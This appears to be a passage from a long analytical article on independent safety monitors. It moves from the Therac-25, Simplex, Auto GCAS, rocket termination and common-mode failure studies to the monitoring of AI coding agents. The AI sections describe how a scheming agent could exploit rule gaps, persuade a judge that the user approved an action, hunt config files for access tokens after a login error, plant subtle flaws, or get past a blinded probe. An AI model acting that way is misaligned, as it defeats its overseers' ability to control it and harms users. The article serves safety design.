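The Therac-20 had the same bug that led to the Tyler deaths on the Therac-25. Frank Borger, a physicist at a radiation therapy centre in Chicago, noticed that his Therac-20 blew fuses whenever a new class of students began to use it. He traced this to the students' unusual ways of editing a prescription, which triggered the bug. The machine's protective circuits stopped the beam from turning on, so the bug was only a nuisance. Such a close comparison between a system with independent safeguards and one without them is rare, even though the two machines differed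 in other ways.

AECL was also warned about a missing safeguard before the last accident. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, a consultant recommended an independent device to verify the position of the turntable, which moves different equipment into the beam. Canada's radiation regulator asked AECL to install one, but the company didn't do so at the time.

In January 1987, a Therac-25 in Yakima, Washington, fired with its turntable in the wrong position. The software checked for this error except when a certain counter was at zero. The counter returned to zero after 255, so the program skipped the check on every 256th pass, and the operator happened to press the "set" button on one of those passes. The patient should have received 86 rads in total and may have received 8,000 to 10,000.

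AECL eventually added the turntable sensor and a hardware circuit that cuts off the beam after a single excessive pulse, whatever the software is doing. As AECL first described it, this circuit still took its readings from the machine's existing radiation sensors, so it was independent of the software but not of all the inputs.

Leveson and Turner warn against blaming the Therac-25 accidents on a single cause, and they criticise AECL's software practices and its slow response to injury reports. They also think it was a mistake to remove standard hardware interlocks when adding computer control. Fixing each bug as it appeared would never have been enough, they argue, because "there will always be another bug". Leveson noted in *The Therac-25* (2017) that software often controls the hardware backups that remain.

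The Therac-20's interlocks kept the bug from hurting anyone, so nobody recognised it until after the deaths on the Therac-25. A good independent safeguard can hide the faults it catches, so operators need to investigate why it stops the machine.

### Pairing a complex channel with a simple one

The Therac-20 comparison suggests that a simple, separate safeguard can greatly reduce harm, but it doesn't show by how much. Multiplying the failure rates of two safety channels usually underestimates how often both fail together, because a case that is hard for one tends to be hard for the other. Littlewood and Rushby found an exception when a complex channel is paired with one simple enough that it might contain no faults.

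Littlewood and Rushby had in mind Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant with two protection systems, or channels, either of which can trip the reactor. The main one ran about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody could plausibly claim that it had no faults, so its engineers had to show only that it would fail on no more than 1 demand in 1,000. The other was hard-wired and did much less. Littlewood and Rushby call such a channel "possibly perfect", where perfect means that it will never have a critical failure however long it runs. The assessors don't know whether the channel is perfect, so they give a probability that it isn't.

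Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. The plant fails to trip only if both fail:

P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect)

The inequality holds because B can fail only if it is imperfect, and the bound conservatively assumes that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. The two probabilities can be multiplied because B's imperfection is a property of its whole design and is the same for every demand, so it gives no information about whether A will fail on this one. Using the probability that B fails on this particular demand instead wouldn't work, because B's failure would suggest that the demand was hard, and therefore that A was more likely to fail too.

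In Littlewood and Rushby's example, channel A fails on 1 demand in 1,000 and channel B has a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect, so the probability that both fail on a given demand is at most 1 in 100,000. If B were instead an ordinary channel that failed on 1 demand in 100 overall, but on half of the demands where A fails, both would fail together on 1 demand in 2,000.

They then add a term for anything that might defeat both channels, such as a shared sensor or a misunderstanding about what counts as dangerous:

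P(both fail) ≤ C + (1 − C) × P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect)

With C at 1 in 100,000, which they consider plausible and cautious, the total is about 1 in 50,000. If engineers then improve both channels so that each probability is 1 in 10,000, the product falls to 1 in 100 million, but the total falls only by about half, to just over 1 in 100,000. Nearly all of the remaining risk then comes from what the channels share, so improving either one further is mostly wasted effort.

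The result depends on several assumptions. B has to be simple enough for people to believe that it may be perfect, ideally with a mathematical proof that its program meets its specification. If B fails even once in the assessors' final tests, that belief is no longer justified and the engineers have to replace the channel. The specification also has to cover the failures that matter, because B is perfect only with respect to the failures it is supposed to prevent. *Modeling the probability of failure on demand*, a later paper by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, extends the approach to a "quasi-perfect" channel.

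The two channels can also become connected in ways the designer didn't intend. In 2005, an Airbus A340 on its way to London lost two engines because the tanks feeding them had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer controlling the pumps was giving correct commands, but a fault kept them from arriving. A separate device monitored the fuel level and could generate a warning, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored that device unless both fuel computers had failed, probably to avoid false alarms. The separate monitor's alarm therefore depended on the aircraft having already recognised that the system was broken.

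For AI, the most doubtful assumption is that A's failures are unrelated to whether B is imperfect. Suppose a coding agent attempts a wrongful deletion on 1 task in 100. The shared server is supposed to refuse all deletions from the agent's account, but there is a 1 in 20 chance that someone has left a gap in the rule. If the agent's deletions are accidents, they get through on at most 1 task in 2,000. An agent that attempts a deletion only after finding a gap would break the assumption. All its attempts would succeed, so harm would occur on 1 task in 100, the same rate as with no rule.

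### Trusted monitoring

The nearest AI equivalent of this pairing is trusted monitoring, in which the capable model is the complex channel and a weaker model checks it. Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, introduced the term in 2023.

"Trusted" refers to the monitor's aims. Operators usually trust these because the model seems too weak to scheme. A long record of good behaviour may add some support, but less for a capable model, which might behave well because it recognises a test. A trusted monitor can still make many mistakes, such as misreading an action, and an agent may be able to fool it.

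Whether a model can be trusted is a fact about the whole model, as perfection is a fact about a whole channel. Its honest mistakes vary from case to case, and nobody could credibly claim that a language model never makes any. So the two sources of failure need separate treatment. If *u* is the probability that the monitor is untrustworthy, and *m* is the share of dangerous actions that it misses by honest mistake, then in the worst case:

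chance of missing a dangerous action = u + (1 − u) × m

Suppose a weak monitor has a 1% chance of being untrustworthy and misses 30% of dangerous actions by mistake. Its overall chance of missing a dangerous action is about 31%. A stronger monitor that misses 10% by mistake has a lower overall chance unless it is more than about 23% likely to be untrustworthy. If only one dangerous action is considered, a designer could therefore be right to prefer the stronger monitor despite serious doubts about its trustworthiness.

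The weak monitor compares better with the strong one when an agent makes repeated attempts. If the weak monitor's unintentional misses were independent, an agent would get ten dangerous actions in a row past it about 6 times in a million. Real misses aren't independent, since an agent can repeat a trick that has worked, but a trusted monitor will probably still catch an agent that keeps trying. An untrustworthy monitor would let all ten actions through, so if the strong model has a 10% chance of being untrustworthy, it has at least a 10% chance of missing the entire series. Trusted monitoring makes the most sense when the worry is a sustained campaign by a scheming model, and much less sense when a single error could be disastrous.

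Researchers can measure how much less accurate a weaker monitor is. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) compared 16 models as monitors of coding agents. Apollo created 2,904 test sessions by inserting failures, such as exposed passwords, unauthorised deletions and ignored instructions, into real coding sessions. Each model read a whole session and rated the severity of one specified kind of failure from 1 to 10. Apollo compared these ratings with reference scores from a more elaborate process, in which several models were told what Apollo had inserted.

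One measure was rank correlation, which is 1 when a monitor puts the sessions in the same order as the reference. Without extended reasoning, the strong models Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 both scored 0.89. Three small models, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored between 0.67 and 0.72. Extended reasoning raised small models' scores by 0.06 to 0.09, which closed less than half of the gap.

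The small models had different weaknesses. Haiku mostly failed to flag violations at all. GPT-5.4 Mini identified them but understated their severity, and Flash-Lite tended to rate how well the agent had done its task. The still smaller GPT-5.4 Nano erred by scoring too severely. When an agent saved a website token that was meant to be public, Nano rated this 8, against a reference score of 2. An operator who stopped agents at 7 or above would have stopped this one by mistake.

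When a fixed score triggers a stop, calibration (how close the scores are to the right values) matters as much as ranking. In one session, an agent that was supposed to fix a bug and write tests also ran a full production pipeline and changed live data. The reference score was 8. Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly identified the violation but scored it 2, and Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 scored it 5, so none of them would have triggered a stop at a threshold of 7.

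Some cheaper monitors did well. Apollo recommends Gemini 3 Flash, which costs about 4 cents a session, compared with 42 cents for Opus 4.8. Averaging the scores of two cheap models often beat a single run of an expensive one. The best combinations used models from different companies, because models from the same family can make similar errors.

These results are more useful for comparing monitors than for predicting how many dangerous actions one would catch. Language models produced the reference scores, so a monitor could do well by sharing their biases. However, the scores matched Apollo's own judgement in 99 of 100 cases checked by hand. The monitors also read finished sessions, so the study didn't test whether they could stop an agent in time. Finally, Apollo inserted the failures for the test, whereas a strong scheming agent would try to hide its actions. The gap between weak and strong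 monitors could well be wider with such an agent, which is the case trusted monitoring is meant for.

### How much a monitor needs to understand

Critics of separation object that a weak monitor can't understand what a strong system is doing. This is a serious problem for some stop conditions, but it hardly matters when the condition is simple to check. A watchdog timer resets a program without analyzing what it does, and the circuit AECL added to the Therac-25 needed only a radiation reading and a limit.

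Apollo's results fit this pattern. Nearly every model was better at rating unauthorised deletions than other failures, and most were worst at ignored instructions. A deletion usually leaves an explicit command in the record, but to recognise an ignored instruction, a monitor has to work out what the user wanted, which may depend on a remark from much earlier in the session. Anthropic's check had the same difficulty when it mistook users' remarks for consent.

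A designer can sometimes replace a difficult judgement with a simple rule. For example, a rule that the agent may not delete anything on the shared server takes almost no judgement to enforce, unlike deciding whether the user wanted a particular branch deleted. The server is also a better place to enforce that rule than a monitor that reads commands, because the agent might put the deletion inside a script with an uninformative name, while the server only has to recognise the deletion when it arrives. The drawback is that users will sometimes want the agent to delete a shared branch and will have to do it themselves.

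How much harm an unnecessary stop does depends on what the stop does. Littlewood and Rushby argue that where unnecessary stops could be dangerous, the chance that the monitor is imperfect at avoiding them may need to be about 1 in a million. They cite a 1997 American Airlines flight on which the aircraft stalled and rolled faster than 40 degrees a second. A monitor treated any roll that fast as bad data and inferred that an electronic connection had failed. It reset the connection, which blanked the pilots' main displays while they were trying to recover. The monitor did what its specification required, but a fast roll was a poor sign of a failed connection.

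They suggest that a better condition for the A340 would be whether the fuel is properly distributed among the tanks. This is simple to check, would have raised the alarm much earlier in the flight, and seems unlikely to cause false alarms. Finding such a condition takes a good understanding of the system, but the designers can do that work in advance, so the monitor itself can remain simple.

Some dangers don't have a condition like that. A coding agent that deliberately plants a subtle security flaw in the software it was asked to write may use only the files and permissions the job requires, and the flaw may look like an ordinary bug. A monitor has to understand the code well enough to find the flaw, and a weaker model may not be able to, however independent it is.

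## The case for observing from inside and stopping from outside

The first two positions put the whole monitor in one place, either inside the system or outside it. A third position splits the monitor up, because observing, deciding and acting don't benefit equally from being close to the system. Observing benefits most, since a probe inside a model may detect a destructive plan before the model has written any command. Acting hardly benefits, because cutting off an agent's access to a server doesn't require knowing why. Deciding falls in between, because information from the system helps a judge but some of it can also mislead. People who hold this position would share with the system whatever parts improve observation, and keep the decision and the means of stopping on parts that the system can't corrupt.

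### The Simplex architecture

Control engineers call their standard design of this kind the Simplex architecture. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, gave a well-known account of it in 2001. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) introduces the idea with a sorting program.

Suppose engineers have proved that a slow sorting program is correct, and also have a fast one that they can't verify. They can still use the fast one safely. It can access the list only through a small verified program, which lets it reorder items but not add, delete or change them. The small program then quickly checks whether the list is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program misses its deadline, the slow one sorts the list instead. The final list is correct whatever the fast program does, and would be correct even if a person did the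 fast sorting by hand.

A sorted list is easy to check, but often nobody can tell whether a command to an aircraft's control surfaces is the correct one. Simplex therefore checks something weaker, which is whether a simple controller could still rescue the aircraft afterwards:

1. A complex controller, which nobody has fully verified, proposes a command.
2. A monitor predicts the state that the command would lead to.
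3. The monitor checks whether this state is in the recoverable region, the set of states from which a simple, verified controller can keep the system safe.
4. If it is, a switch passes the command on, even though the command may be a poor one.
5. If it isn't, the switch rejects the command and puts the simple controller in charge.

The switch has to act while recovery is still possible, which may be well before anything looks wrong. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, use the example of a car heading for a wall. A car two feet from the wall at 100 miles an hour hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can stop it in time. If the car is moving at speed *v* and its brakes slow it at rate *a*, it needs a distance of *v*²/2*a* to stop. If the monitor and switch take time *t* to react, and the car holds its speed meanwhile, they have to start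 reacting at a distance of at least:

d = v × t + v² / (2a)

At 20 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 8 metres per second every second, the car needs 25 metres to stop. A half-second delay in the monitor adds another 10 metres. A slow monitor can still be safe if its designers know how slow it is, but it has to intervene earlier, so it will interrupt more drives that would have ended safely.

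Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a working example. Its normal controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft, and its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which were simple and well understood and had been in service for over 25 years. While the normal controller is in use, the aircraft should stay within the conditions in which the secondary controller could keep it stable.

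The guarantee requires engineers to show that faults in the complex software can't corrupt the simple controller or the switch, and that the simple controller will run on time. The controller also has to be simple enough for them to verify, like Littlewood and Rushby's "possibly perfect" channel.

### Run-time assurance for aircraft

Aviation engineers call the broader approach run-time assurance. One example is Auto GCAS, which keeps F-16 fighters from hitting the ground and in which the complex controller is a human pilot. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds while the instructor shouted over the radio. Auto GCAS then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

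Auto GCAS takes its data from the aircraft's own navigation system, but its decision is simple. It predicts the path of one fixed recovery manoeuvre and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. If the path comes within a safety buffer of the terrain, the system takes over, then hands control back once the aircraft is clear.

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), the second edition of standard F3269, sets out the design for unmanned aircraft. It covers software that manufacturers can't certify in the usual way, including machine learning. The designer builds four trusted parts around this software. An input manager checks incoming data, a safety monitor evaluates behaviour, a recovery function provides a safe alternative, and a switch selects whether the software or the recovery function controls the aircraft.

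The standard defines two boundaries. The outer one marks what the aircraft must never do, and crossing it counts as a failure of the whole arrangement. Crossing the inner one triggers the recovery function. The gap between them must be wide enough to cover every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery.

The standard also makes designers work out where the protection applies. At each operating point, the aircraft needs both a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function that can deal with it:

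protected conditions = (conditions a monitor covers) ∩ (conditions a recovery function covers)

If the monitors cover 95% of operating conditions and the recovery functions cover 90%, the aircraft could be protected in as few as 85% of conditions. The designer then has to extend the coverage or forbid the aircraft from operating in the unprotected conditions.

A monitor may need to read the complex software's output, but corrupt output could damage the monitor. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, report that the working group revising the standard was still debating whether to send the output through the input manager first. The 2021 edition does so. The trusted parts must also meet the same level of assurance that the complex software would have needed, so the savings come from their simplicity rather than from lower standards.

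A Simplex switch can be abrupt. Other designs adjust each command by the smallest amount that keeps the system safe. Hobbs and colleagues describe this approach as smoother but more demanding to compute. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) still favours Simplex when time and computing power are limited.

### Command-and-monitor pairs

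On Airbus's fly-by-wire aircraft, computers move the control surfaces in response to the pilot's inputs. *Airbus Fly-by-Wire* (Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris) gives two requirements for this system: it must not send erroneous signals, and it must remain available. A computer that shuts down at the slightest doubt would meet the first requirement but not the second.

Airbus puts a monitor in each flight control computer and several of these computers in each aircraft. Sommerville (2004), in *Software Engineering Case Studies*, shows a command unit and a monitor unit side by side, with a comparator between them. Both units work out what the control surface should do. If their results disagree, the computer withdraws, which is safe only because another is ready to take over. Slides from Airbus (2004) show control passing from one primary computer to the other, then to the two secondary computers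 in turn.

The two cores of a lockstep processor run the same program, so they share its bugs. Airbus's flight control computers differ from each other much more. According to Birkbeck's *The Airbus Flight Control System Architecture*, different teams write the software for each channel in different programming languages. The primary and secondary computers use different processors, with chipsets from different manufacturers. Sommerville adds that different companies design and supply the two types of computer. The secondary software is also simpler and provides only the critical functions.

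Sha's 2001 paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, puts more weight on that last difference. According to Foo's summary, splitting a development budget between diverse versions can make a system more or less reliable, depending on how the versions fit together. A simple, reliable core that can perform the critical functions matters most.

### Ending a rocket's flight

A rocket that veers off course has no second controller that can bring it back, so the safe response is to end the flight before it reaches people. Traditionally, a safety officer on the ground made that decision. The officer followed the rocket by radar and telemetry and could send a coded radio signal to onboard receivers, which would set off explosive charges. This kept the decision away from possible faults on the rocket. But it depended on tracking stations and a radio link, and a rocket in trouble may be hard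 to reach by radio.

Autonomous flight termination moves the decision on board. Before launch, engineers load rules, including the boundaries the rocket must stay within. A dedicated computer then works out the rocket's position and speed and where it would come down if its engines stopped. If that point crosses a boundary, the computer fires the charges. SpaceX's Falcon 9 has flown with such a system since 2017.

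The decision to terminate is now made on the rocket, closer to its faults, and a fire could in principle reach the system that makes it. In exchange, termination no longer depends on a radio link working while the rocket is failing. Designers limit the added risk by giving the termination system its own sensors, power and logic, so that it doesn't need the main flight computer to work or to report the rocket's position correctly. How independent the system is depends much more on what it relies on than on its distance from the faults.

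In April 2023, SpaceX's full Starship rocket lost control and began to tumble on its first flight. The termination system detected the problem, correctly issued the destruct command and fired its charges, but the stop came late because the rocket stayed in one piece for about another 40 seconds, by Elon Musk's estimate. SpaceX strengthened and requalified the system before the next flight.

A test that ended when the charges fired would have counted this as a success. Similarly, after an operator revokes a coding agent's password, a connection the agent opened earlier may still work, so a test of the stop has to check that the server refuses the agent's next command.

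### A coding agent with a probe, a judge and a gateway

For a coding agent, the third position suggests a system with three parts. A probe inside the model reports anything suspicious. A separate model judges each command based on the command and the user's request, without seeing the agent's justification. A gateway on another machine holds the passwords and access tokens for the shared server, and uses them only for commands the separate model has approved.

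Suppose the user again asks the agent to "clean up old branches". The probe might flag the plan early, and the judge would not approve a deletion on the shared server. The agent couldn't run the command another way, because it never had the password. If the agent fooled the judge, the gateway could still enforce a fixed limit, such as one deleted branch per approval. The gateway would block requests if it lost contact with the judge, which would interrupt some work. For payments, it could require approvals that rest on separate sources of evidence.

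Claude Code's auto mode, a deployed system, partly fits this pattern, most closely in its judge. Anthropic removes the agent's own messages from the record the judge reads because the agent might talk the judge into a bad decision, for example by writing that the user had implicitly approved an action earlier. When Anthropic tried including those messages and the command results, the judge did worse on Anthropic's test of overeager actions. Anthropic thinks a shorter record is easier to read and leaves less room for the agent's framing. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the judge evaluates the script's contents as well as the command that runs it.

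Auto mode also has a probe, but this one scans the files, web pages and command output that the agent is about to read, and adds a warning if they seem to contain planted instructions. An attacker therefore has to get text past the probe and then make the agent issue a command that looks acceptable to a judge that has never read that text. This design guards against outsiders more than against the agent's own intentions. Anthropic acknowledges that catching a model whose actions look harmless but whose reasoning reveals bad intent would require a monitor that reads the reasoning.

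Anthropic's description of auto mode doesn't include a gateway. In one incident, an agent hit a login error and searched settings and configuration files for other access tokens. Auto mode blocks this if the judge recognises what the agent is doing, whereas with a gateway there would be no tokens to find. Anthropic has since added "hard denies" for actions such as sending secrets outside the company, which the judge should never approve even if the user asks. But a hard deny also works only if the judge recognises the action. Auto mode therefore separates the decision to stop an action from the agent quite well, but it separates the means of stopping it much less.

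Anthropic has compared this judge with the people it replaces. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, perhaps often without reading them. In a controlled study, Anthropic gave 1,053 paid testers a coding session each and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

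Willison, a software developer and blogger, pointed out that this still leaves 11% that auto mode would have allowed. Adding human review would have raised the total caught only from 937 to 943. The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed (5%), compared with 15% of the ones it blocked. They weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. But in real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested was also more common under manual approval (6.3%) than in auto mode (2.4%). Users choose which mode to work in, so some of that difference may come from the kind of work they were doing.

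### Where the design is vulnerable

The obvious objection is that the inside sensor is still shared. In October 2008, a unit that supplies air and motion data failed on a Qantas Airbus at 37,000 feet, and the autopilot disconnected. According to Cousot (2009), the flight computers on such an aircraft still act to prevent dangers like a stall when the crew is flying by hand. The faulty unit sent them false readings that suggested a stall, and the computers pushed the nose down, injuring more than 100 people. Comparing a command unit with a monitor unit doesn't expose this kind of error if both use the same bad reading.

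Hobbs and colleagues describe the equivalent danger for Auto GCAS, which could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground if the navigation system failed. Its designers therefore made it check for missing signals and implausible values. Auto GCAS fails open, meaning that it doesn't intervene if a supporting system has failed. This makes sense when the pilot is usually able to fly.

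For AI monitors, the third position has a fairly good answer, which is to let the probe raise alarms but never clear an action. Suppose the judge misses 20% of dangerous commands and a healthy probe misses 10%. If either can block a command, at most 10% get past both. If something blinds the probe, that figure rises to the judge's 20%. The drawbacks are that there are more false stops and the judge has to review everything. In Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's cascades, by contrast, a low score from the probe is enough to clear the text, so an attacker who blinds the probe also bypasses the larger model.

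Splitting a monitor up also creates more connections, and each can fail. Hobbs and colleagues warn that run-time assurance adds cost, components and openings for attackers, and advise against it where a simple controller would do the whole job. A gateway that holds every password is an attractive target. Inside a Claude Code subagent, the main agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so a task that the user never wanted can look authorised. Anthropic therefore has the judge check the task before the main agent hands it over, while the judge can still compare it with what the user said.

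Designers can reduce such faults by keeping the connections few and testing the whole path from alarm to stop, but they can't eliminate the faults entirely. The third position therefore depends on the added faults doing less harm than the shared ones they replace. That seems plausible for a gateway with a short list of rules, but less plausible for a chain of several models passing messages to one another.

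The hardest objection is that someone has to define the safe region. Physics defines it for a car approaching a wall, though people still have to choose the margin. For Auto GCAS, test pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers decided from the pilots' ratings that a recovery would not be a nuisance if it began within 1.5 seconds of the last possible moment. One pilot said that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to turn the system off.

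No equation gives the recoverable region for a coding agent, but designers can enlarge it by making more actions reversible. Anthropic already lets the agent edit most project files without review because users can inspect and undo the edits through version control. A gateway could make deletions reversible too by keeping a copy of each deleted branch for a week, so the judge's mistakes would matter less.

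Other harms can't be undone. Once an agent has posted a company's private code on a public site, no controller can recall it, so the boundary has to come before the upload and the judge has to detect what the upload contains. For a planted security flaw, nobody can say in advance where the boundary should be. If the judge misses the flaw, the gateway will deliver the code like any other approved change.

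## What reliability engineering found about common-mode failure

All three positions depend on how often one fault defeats both a system and its monitor. Engineers have long studied the similar question of how often two redundant channels that do the same job fail at the same time. Their results come from pumps, rockets and student programs, so not all of them apply to AI monitors. But they show how misleading calculations that assume independence can be.

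### The beta factor

If a shutdown device sits idle until an emergency, nobody notices that it has broken until the next test. Let λ be the rate of undetected failures and τ the time between tests. At time *t* after a test, the chance that the device has broken is about λ*t*, as long as this is small. An emergency can come at any point between tests, so the device's average probability of failure on demand is the average of λ*t* over the interval, which is λτ/2.

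If a second device is tested at the same time as the first and the two break independently, the chance that both are broken at time *t* is (λ*t*)², which averages (λτ)²/3. This is a third more than the square of one device's average, because both devices are most likely to be broken just before a test.

With shared causes, a fraction β (the beta factor) of each device's failures also disables the other. Each device then breaks alone at a rate of (1 − β)λ, and both break together at a rate of βλ:

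average probability that both fail on demand ≈ ((1 − β)λτ)²/3 + βλτ/2

Suppose λτ is 0.02, so that a device breaks in about 1 test interval in 50. One device alone has an average probability of failure of 0.01. A second device improves on this as follows:

| β | Probability that both fail | Improvement over one device |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00013 | 75 times |
| 1% | 0.00023 | 43 times |
| 7% | 0.0008 | 12 times |
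| 10% | 0.0011 | 9 times |
| 40% | 0.0040 | 2.5 times |

At a β of 10%, shared causes account for about 90% of the risk. Adding a third device would lower the risk only from 0.0011 to 0.0010 if shared causes disable all three. Using devices that fail half as often would roughly halve the risk, whereas it would cut the risk to a quarter if failures were independent.

Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, cites a 1981 study of redundant hardware by Bourne, Edwards and colleagues, who had some data for β values between 0.07 and 0.4. Their example is a system that needs two of its three components to work and may fail no more than 1 time in 1,000. Each component could fail 18 times in 1,000 if failures were independent, but only about 5 times in 1,000 with realistic shared causes.

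Designers often have to estimate β before they have any field data. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, provides a scoring method. Assessors award points for defences such as physical separation, different technologies and staff training, then convert the total into a β for a two-channel system. β ranges from 0.5% to 5% for the logic and from 1% to 10% for sensors and final elements, so even a perfect score doesn't give zero. Most of these values are lower than those in Bourne and colleagues' data, so a designer who relies on a good score needs a reason to expect better results than older equipment achieved.

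Littlewood questions whether β stays constant as components improve. Suppose engineers halve a device's failure rate by removing only faults that affect a single channel. The shared faults remain, so a β of 10% becomes 20%. If the improvements instead halve both kinds of failure, β stays at 10%. Littlewood found little hard evidence either way.

### Two identical backups on Ariane 5

The beta factor suits devices that wear out, because two identical pumps rarely wear out at the same moment. Identical programs, however, can fail at the same moment. In June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket, flight 501, broke up about 40 seconds into its flight sequence, even though it carried a backup for the unit that failed.

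The rocket had two inertial reference systems, which measured its orientation and movement. One was active, and the other ran as a backup with the same hardware and software. According to the official inquiry board, both tried to convert a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a format too small to hold it. The backup shut down first, and the active unit followed 72 milliseconds later. The active unit then sent out diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go, and the rocket veered off course and broke up.

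The software came from Ariane 4, which never built up enough horizontal speed early in its flight to cause the error. The calculation that failed wasn't useful after lift-off.

The board also criticised the decision to have a unit shut down when it detected this kind of error. The designers had been thinking about random hardware faults, where it makes sense to shut down the faulty unit and switch to the backup. But a software error will usually be in the backup too, so for this fault β was effectively 1.

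One copy of a program can survive some faults that stop an identical copy if the two are in different states. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) cites a study of Tandem computers, which ran two copies of the same software on loosely connected machines. The second copy survived 82% of the software failures that stopped the first, because many of those failures depended on what else the machine was doing. Ariane's two units lacked this protection because they were measuring the same movement at almost the same time.

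### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

If copies share their bugs, the obvious remedy is to write the program more than once. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs from the same specification, the programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority's answer. Supporters hoped the teams would make different mistakes. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently.

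The task was to decide from radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. The decision depended on 15 geometric conditions, such as whether a set of points could fit inside a circle of a given size. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine each wrote a program in Pascal. They were told not to discuss the work with one another.

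Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson used different tests for each program, so that the tests wouldn't filter out the same faults from every program. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program. Each program produced 241 yes-or-no results per input, and a mistake in any one of these results counted as a failure.

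The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was about 7 in 10,000. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same input about 126 times, and three or more less than once. Instead, two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, and three or more on 704. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed.

Programs written by students at different universities still failed on the same inputs. One Virginia program failed on 71 inputs, and two of the Irvine programs failed on all 71.

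Some of the shared mistakes were easy to understand. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can measure the angle at one of them. If the points are in line, the angle is 0 degrees at either end point and 180 degrees at the middle one. More than one student forgot the second case. This caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program also failed on all 37 of those inputs. Knight and Leveson think the students who made this mistake didn't understand the geometry well enough. They don't blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had already helped to debug.

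In a later paper on the same data, Knight and Leveson report that three programs voting together failed on average about 4 times in 100,000, compared with 7 in 10,000 for a single program. N-version programming therefore improved reliability a great deal, although independent failures would have given a rate of about 1 in a million. Littlewood and colleagues point out that, despite the average improvement, some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

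### The criticisms and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped propose N-version programming, and several of his former students at UCLA criticised the experiment for years. Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

The critics thought the students had worked too casually, and that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied that their programs were more reliable than the programs in the UCLA experiments that published failure rates. In one of those experiments, the average program failed on 27% of inputs, though the inputs may have been deliberately difficult. Knight and Leveson also argued that the critics needed a controlled experiment to show that a different process would reduce shared failures, and nobody had run one.

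Avizienis and a colleague also pointed to their own later experiment, in which six teams each wrote a flight control program in a different language. The teams and testers found 82 faults before accepting the programs, and only one pair of faults was identical. But the experimenters had only counted faults in the code, and hadn't tested whether the programs failed on the same inputs. Different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, as Knight and Leveson had seen in their own data, sometimes with faults in unrelated parts of the programs.

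Another complaint was that the task was too small to allow much diversity, with a specification of only 6 pages compared with 64 for the flight control program. Knight and Leveson replied that their specification was short because it left the choice of methods to the programmers. The 64-page specification prescribed algorithms in detail, which would have made the programs more alike.

Mark Joseph, one of the former students, objected that Knight and Leveson counted a failure whenever most of the programs were wrong, even if their answers differed and the system could detect the disagreement. They replied that a system that gives no answer has still failed. Joseph has a point about safety systems, such as the Swedish railway system described in Knight and Leveson's own 1986 paper, which turns the signals red when its two programs disagree. But detecting disagreement wouldn't help if two AI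 monitors that can only allow or block an action were both wrong about a dangerous one, because both would allow it.

The best evidence against the critics came from a larger NASA project, reported in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. Teams at four universities wrote 20 programs from one specification, using a process close to the one Avizienis recommended. According to Knight and Leveson, those programs didn't fail independently either. John Kelly, one of their critics, was in the group that did the analysis.

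Knight and Leveson clearly had the stronger argument about independence. They also cautioned that their result applied to one program and didn't show that N-version programming was useless. It was still an open question whether a better process could make shared faults much rarer.

### Why separate programmers fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how programs written separately could fail together. They imagine all the programs that programmers might write for a task and define θ(*x*) as the share that would fail on input *x*, so harder inputs have a higher θ.

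Pick two programs at random and give them both the input *x*. Because the programmers worked separately, the chance that both fail is θ(*x*)². But nobody knows which input will come next, so the overall chance is the average of θ² over all inputs:

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

Here E[θ] is the average of θ, which is also the failure rate of a typical program. Its square is the rate at which two programs would both fail if their failures were independent. Var(θ), the variance, measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. It can't be negative, so two programs chosen this way never do better on average than they would if their failures were independent, and they do equally well only if every input is equally hard.

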